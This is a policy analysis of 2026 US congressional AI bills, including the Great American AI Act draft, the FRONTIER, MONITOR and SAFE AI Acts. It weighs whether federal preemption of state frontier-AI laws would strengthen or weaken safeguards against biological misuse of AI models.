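Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more substantial offer on 4 June 2026. With four colleagues, they released a 269-page discussion draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already faced significant opposition over the idea, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

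The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) goes further than the state laws on several points that matter for biology. The state laws count a model's help with a biological weapon only if it is "expert-level", while the draft would count any help that is not publicly available if it created a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Outside auditors licensed by CAISI, the federal testing unit, would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it had followed its own framework.

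The draft would also require developers to report "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read naturally, that phrase includes a reliable way to bypass a model's biological filters, even if nobody has been hurt. None of the three state laws clearly requires developers to report this.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI so far. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) nevertheless identifies two defects in the proposal's duties. First, if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate, it is unclear whether the developer would have to improve them. Second, the whistleblower section protects only people who report violations of federal law, so a biologist who warned officials about a dangerous but lawful weakness would have to rely on state law for protection.

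People disagree about which state laws the draft bill would override. It would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override laws such as SB 315. But Bullock expects it to override all three state laws on catastrophic risk and others, including parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

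The draft's wording supports Bullock. It defines development to include testing a model before release and deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds, which is much of what a biological safety framework covers. State rules on activities after release, such as account monitoring, would be more likely to survive because the draft exempts them. The draft also preserves general laws and common-law claims for damages, so California could still have brought its consumer-law suit against OpenAI.

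The override of state law would cover more than the federal duties that would replace it. It would apply to the development of any AI model, while the duties would apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by companies with revenue above $50 million, and the audits only to larger developers. No federal duty would require the maker of a specialised protein-design model to test it for dangerous uses, and states could no longer fill that existing gap by requiring the tests themselves.

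Bullock's larger objection concerns laws that states have not yet written. If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, the override would have lasted until January 2030. Bullock expects risks to grow during that period and states to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026. The federal audit scheme would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Bullock thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good, but would accept an override limited to state laws on the same subjects as the new federal duties.

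### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate

Obernolte and Trahan soon moved towards that narrower trade. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Obernolte's office presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would need an outside body to continuously assess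 whether their safeguards were adequate.

Two powers would have gone beyond anything in the state laws. A Commerce official would have set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer comply with an almost empty one. The commerce secretary could also have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Breaking a suspension order could have cost $10 million a day for each violation.

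The July bill's incident-reporting rule was weaker than the June draft's in one respect. It went back to a definition close to the states', which mostly requires theft of the model, loss of control or actual harm, so a bypass of safeguards that had hurt no one would not clearly count as an incident. However, larger developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks arising from their models, which might have covered a serious bypass.

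The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it regulated: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would probably also have blocked the Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months. But states might still have been able to regulate specialised biological models, because this preemption, unlike the June one, applied only to frontier AI.

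The Senate was working on its own bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. Six days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. On 9 October, a deal on the bill, reportedly from the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, still seemed far off, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

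Anthropic also circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic had said in June that it would accept preemption of state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. If the leaked draft is the standard for that comparison, the condition protects less than it seemed to.

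### Three bills that spare stronger state laws

By early December, the leading proposals no longer included an override of stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

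| Proposal | Main federal provisions relevant to biological risk | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | More technical capacity in security agencies; no testing duty for developers | Would end most duties |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Frameworks, licensed auditors, reports of failed safeguards | Would suspend most duties for three years |
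| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Minimum content for frameworks, audits, emergency orders | Would bar state duties on the same subjects |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Outside verification and power to block models; no binding safety standards | Stronger laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Outside verification and government approval before release | Stronger laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Government testing, safety standards and power to block models | Stronger laws remain |

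The SAFE AI Act would strengthen biological testing the most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, whereas the state laws let each developer set its own.

Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect on routine testing before the middle of 2028. But the commerce secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once. The draft's liability rule covers unintended actions that a model takes against other people, and may not apply when a user deliberately gets the model's help with a weapon.

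Jacobs, a Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. The proposal is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Removing the override may therefore be why the bill lost its Republican co-leader.

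### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and Irwin reported before the election that Democrats feared Republicans would use the final weeks to force through a bill of their choosing. From January, any override that most Democrats oppose will be much harder to pass.

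A strong floor would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. In March his administration wanted to keep states from regulating AI development and opposed a new federal regulator. Its position has since changed, at least on federal oversight. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to approving models before release.

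Federal oversight is therefore growing without a statute that defines it. In July, Bullock cited the June export directive against Anthropic's models and warned that, if Congress did nothing, security officials would deal with each risk case by case, under legal powers not written for AI. The same officials, or their successors, could drop the audits as quickly as they introduced them.

### Four designs for a federal law

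Possible federal laws differ in whether they would stop states from regulating and in what they would require of developers. The table shows what would happen to a biological safeguard, such as a filter on dangerous virology questions, under four such laws. Developers would still have to meet EU requirements for models sold in the EU under all four.

| Design | Testing | Audits | Incident reports | Enforcement |
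|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override with no replacement | Developer decides whether and how to test for US purposes | None required | None under AI law | General consumer and liability law, if the override spares it |
| Ceiling with weak duties, such as a national version of SB 53 | Developer describes and follows its own tests | None required | Mostly after harm | Federal fines if the developer breaks its own framework |
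| Ceiling with strong duties, such as the July FRONTIER Act | Federal minimum for the developer's framework | Compliance audits; at the largest companies, assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | To the federal regulator, with copies to states that opt in | Federal fines and suspension orders; states can enforce the federal rules |
| Floor, such as the SAFE AI Act | Government tests models, and states can require more | Illinois audits continue, and states can add others | Federal and state reports | Federal and state |

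Suppose the developer wants to weaken the filter because scientists complain that it blocks their work. If state laws were overridden and not replaced, it could do so without publishing anything in the United States or asking anyone. Few developers would drop their filters overnight, since they adopted them without being legally required to. But the law would no longer help a safety team that wanted to keep one.

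If federal law set weak duties and barred states from adding stronger ones, a developer would have to publish and explain any material change to its framework. It could still make the change, and no state could require an independent biologist to check whether a new filter was good enough.

Bullock approves of the light touch of California's SB 53 as a state law, but points out that a company can comply with documents that contain little of substance. The example is xAI, whose framework describes its risk reduction only briefly and in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand the detail that competitors provide. Other states can add to such a law, as Illinois did with audits. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred additions, the weakest framework acceptable in California would become the national minimum, and only Congress could raise it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight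 Project, a campaign group, similarly told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

A federal ceiling with strong duties could protect the filter better than today's state laws. If one of the largest companies weakened its filter, an outside assessor could find the new version inadequate. If the change created an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend the model. The design's weakness is that it depends on one department, Commerce. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules, but they could not write stricter ones if Commerce set the minimum too low.

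If federal law set a floor, a state could act when federal officials did not. Developers would have to duplicate some work, but less than one might expect from the number of laws, because the states' equivalence clauses let a federal standard replace some or all of the duties their laws impose. The practical difficulty is getting Congress to pass a floor.

### How Congress has overridden states before

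*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that across many earlier technologies Congress has rarely overridden state law without putting a federal rule in its place. The study adds that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate in a field. Congress must also create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. An override with no replacement would therefore be unusual and open to challenge. In July 2025, the Senate defeated one such override, a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws.

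Their examples show several ways to divide the work:

- In aviation, Congress created a single federal agency in 1958 after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft that followed separate flight rules.
- For vehicle emissions, Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but let California seek permission to keep its own. Manufacturers found that they could live with two standards.
- When food companies feared a tangle of state nutrition labels in the late 1980s, Congress wrote tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change.
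- After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress replaced its law with a far weaker federal standard less than a month after it took effect.

The nutrition rules resemble a ceiling with strong duties, while the Vermont case resembles one with weak duties. But Vermont is a poor precedent for weakening biological safeguards. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no extra risk, so a weak labelling rule gave up little safety. Experts do not broadly agree on how much the newest AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

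Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that differences between state laws usually justify federal preemption only if the industry also has a truly national market, in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. They think AI model development meets this test better than most uses of AI do, and they see a particularly clear need for federal expertise on chemical and biological weapons. But in September 2025 they found that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not occurred. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws, but their requirements are similar enough that a developer can comply with all of them.

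### From the cost of fragmentation to an override

For biological safeguards, the burdens of fragmentation justify federal preemption only if they fall on the people who maintain the safeguards, a milder remedy would not remove those burdens, and the federal replacement would protect at least as well as the rules it displaces. Supporters of preemption often argue directly from the burdens to the need for an override without showing that these conditions hold.

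Federal preemption could save specialists a modest amount of time. Even at a generous estimate of 500 hours a year per regime, replacing three state laws with one federal law would save a biological safety team 1,000 hours a year if each state required a separate filing, and about 100 if the states shared one. Congress could achieve much of this saving by creating a common reporting form, or states could do so by accepting one another's filings, and no state would have to give up its audits.

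A stronger federal law might also take more staff time than the state laws it replaced, because continuous outside assessment would involve a company's biologists more deeply than preparing three similar documents does. The extra time could be worthwhile, but it means supporters can't promise both much less compliance work and much stronger protection.

Even a well-designed override could fail while it was taking effect. If it banned state duties at once but delayed the federal duties by 18 months, developers would be under neither set of duties in the meantime. Officials created a similar problem for DNA screening in 2025, when they put one federal rule in doubt long before its replacement was ready.

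### What supporters can say in reply

Federal scientists can use classified intelligence about weapons threats to design biological tests for AI models, and states cannot. This is a better argument for preemption than compliance costs. A state that required different tests could divert the few qualified biologists to a less urgent danger. It could also ask for disclosures that reveal which methods worry the federal government.

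This is a good reason for Congress to put federal experts in charge of the most sensitive tests, and perhaps to stop states from requiring competing ones. It does not justify ending the current state requirements, which let developers choose their tests and allow redactions. An Illinois auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing why intelligence agencies care about a particular virus.

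Bullock argues more broadly for federal capacity. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding, and SB 315 gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. A federal regulator could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and remove auditors that approved everything. If AI becomes a serious national security threat, the federal government will have to manage it, and it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. But Congress could give the regulator these powers without overriding any state law.

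The political argument for an override is harder to answer. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan bargains, in which supporters of regulation get a federal rule and companies escape a growing number of state ones. If Congress will pass strong duties only in exchange for an override, the realistic alternative is the present state laws with no federal statute, rather than an ideal federal minimum that states could exceed. For biological safeguards, the July FRONTIER Act might have been worth accepting an override, because no state's frontier law lets it suspend a dangerous model or set a minimum standard for the model's safeguards.

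The three December bills suggest that Congress may not have to override state law to set federal rules, but none of them has passed. If negotiators accept an override, they can limit the risk through its wording. The ban on state duties could begin only when the federal rules were in force and the first auditors had licences. It could cover only the models and risks that those rules covered, and end if Congress or a later administration withdrew the rules.
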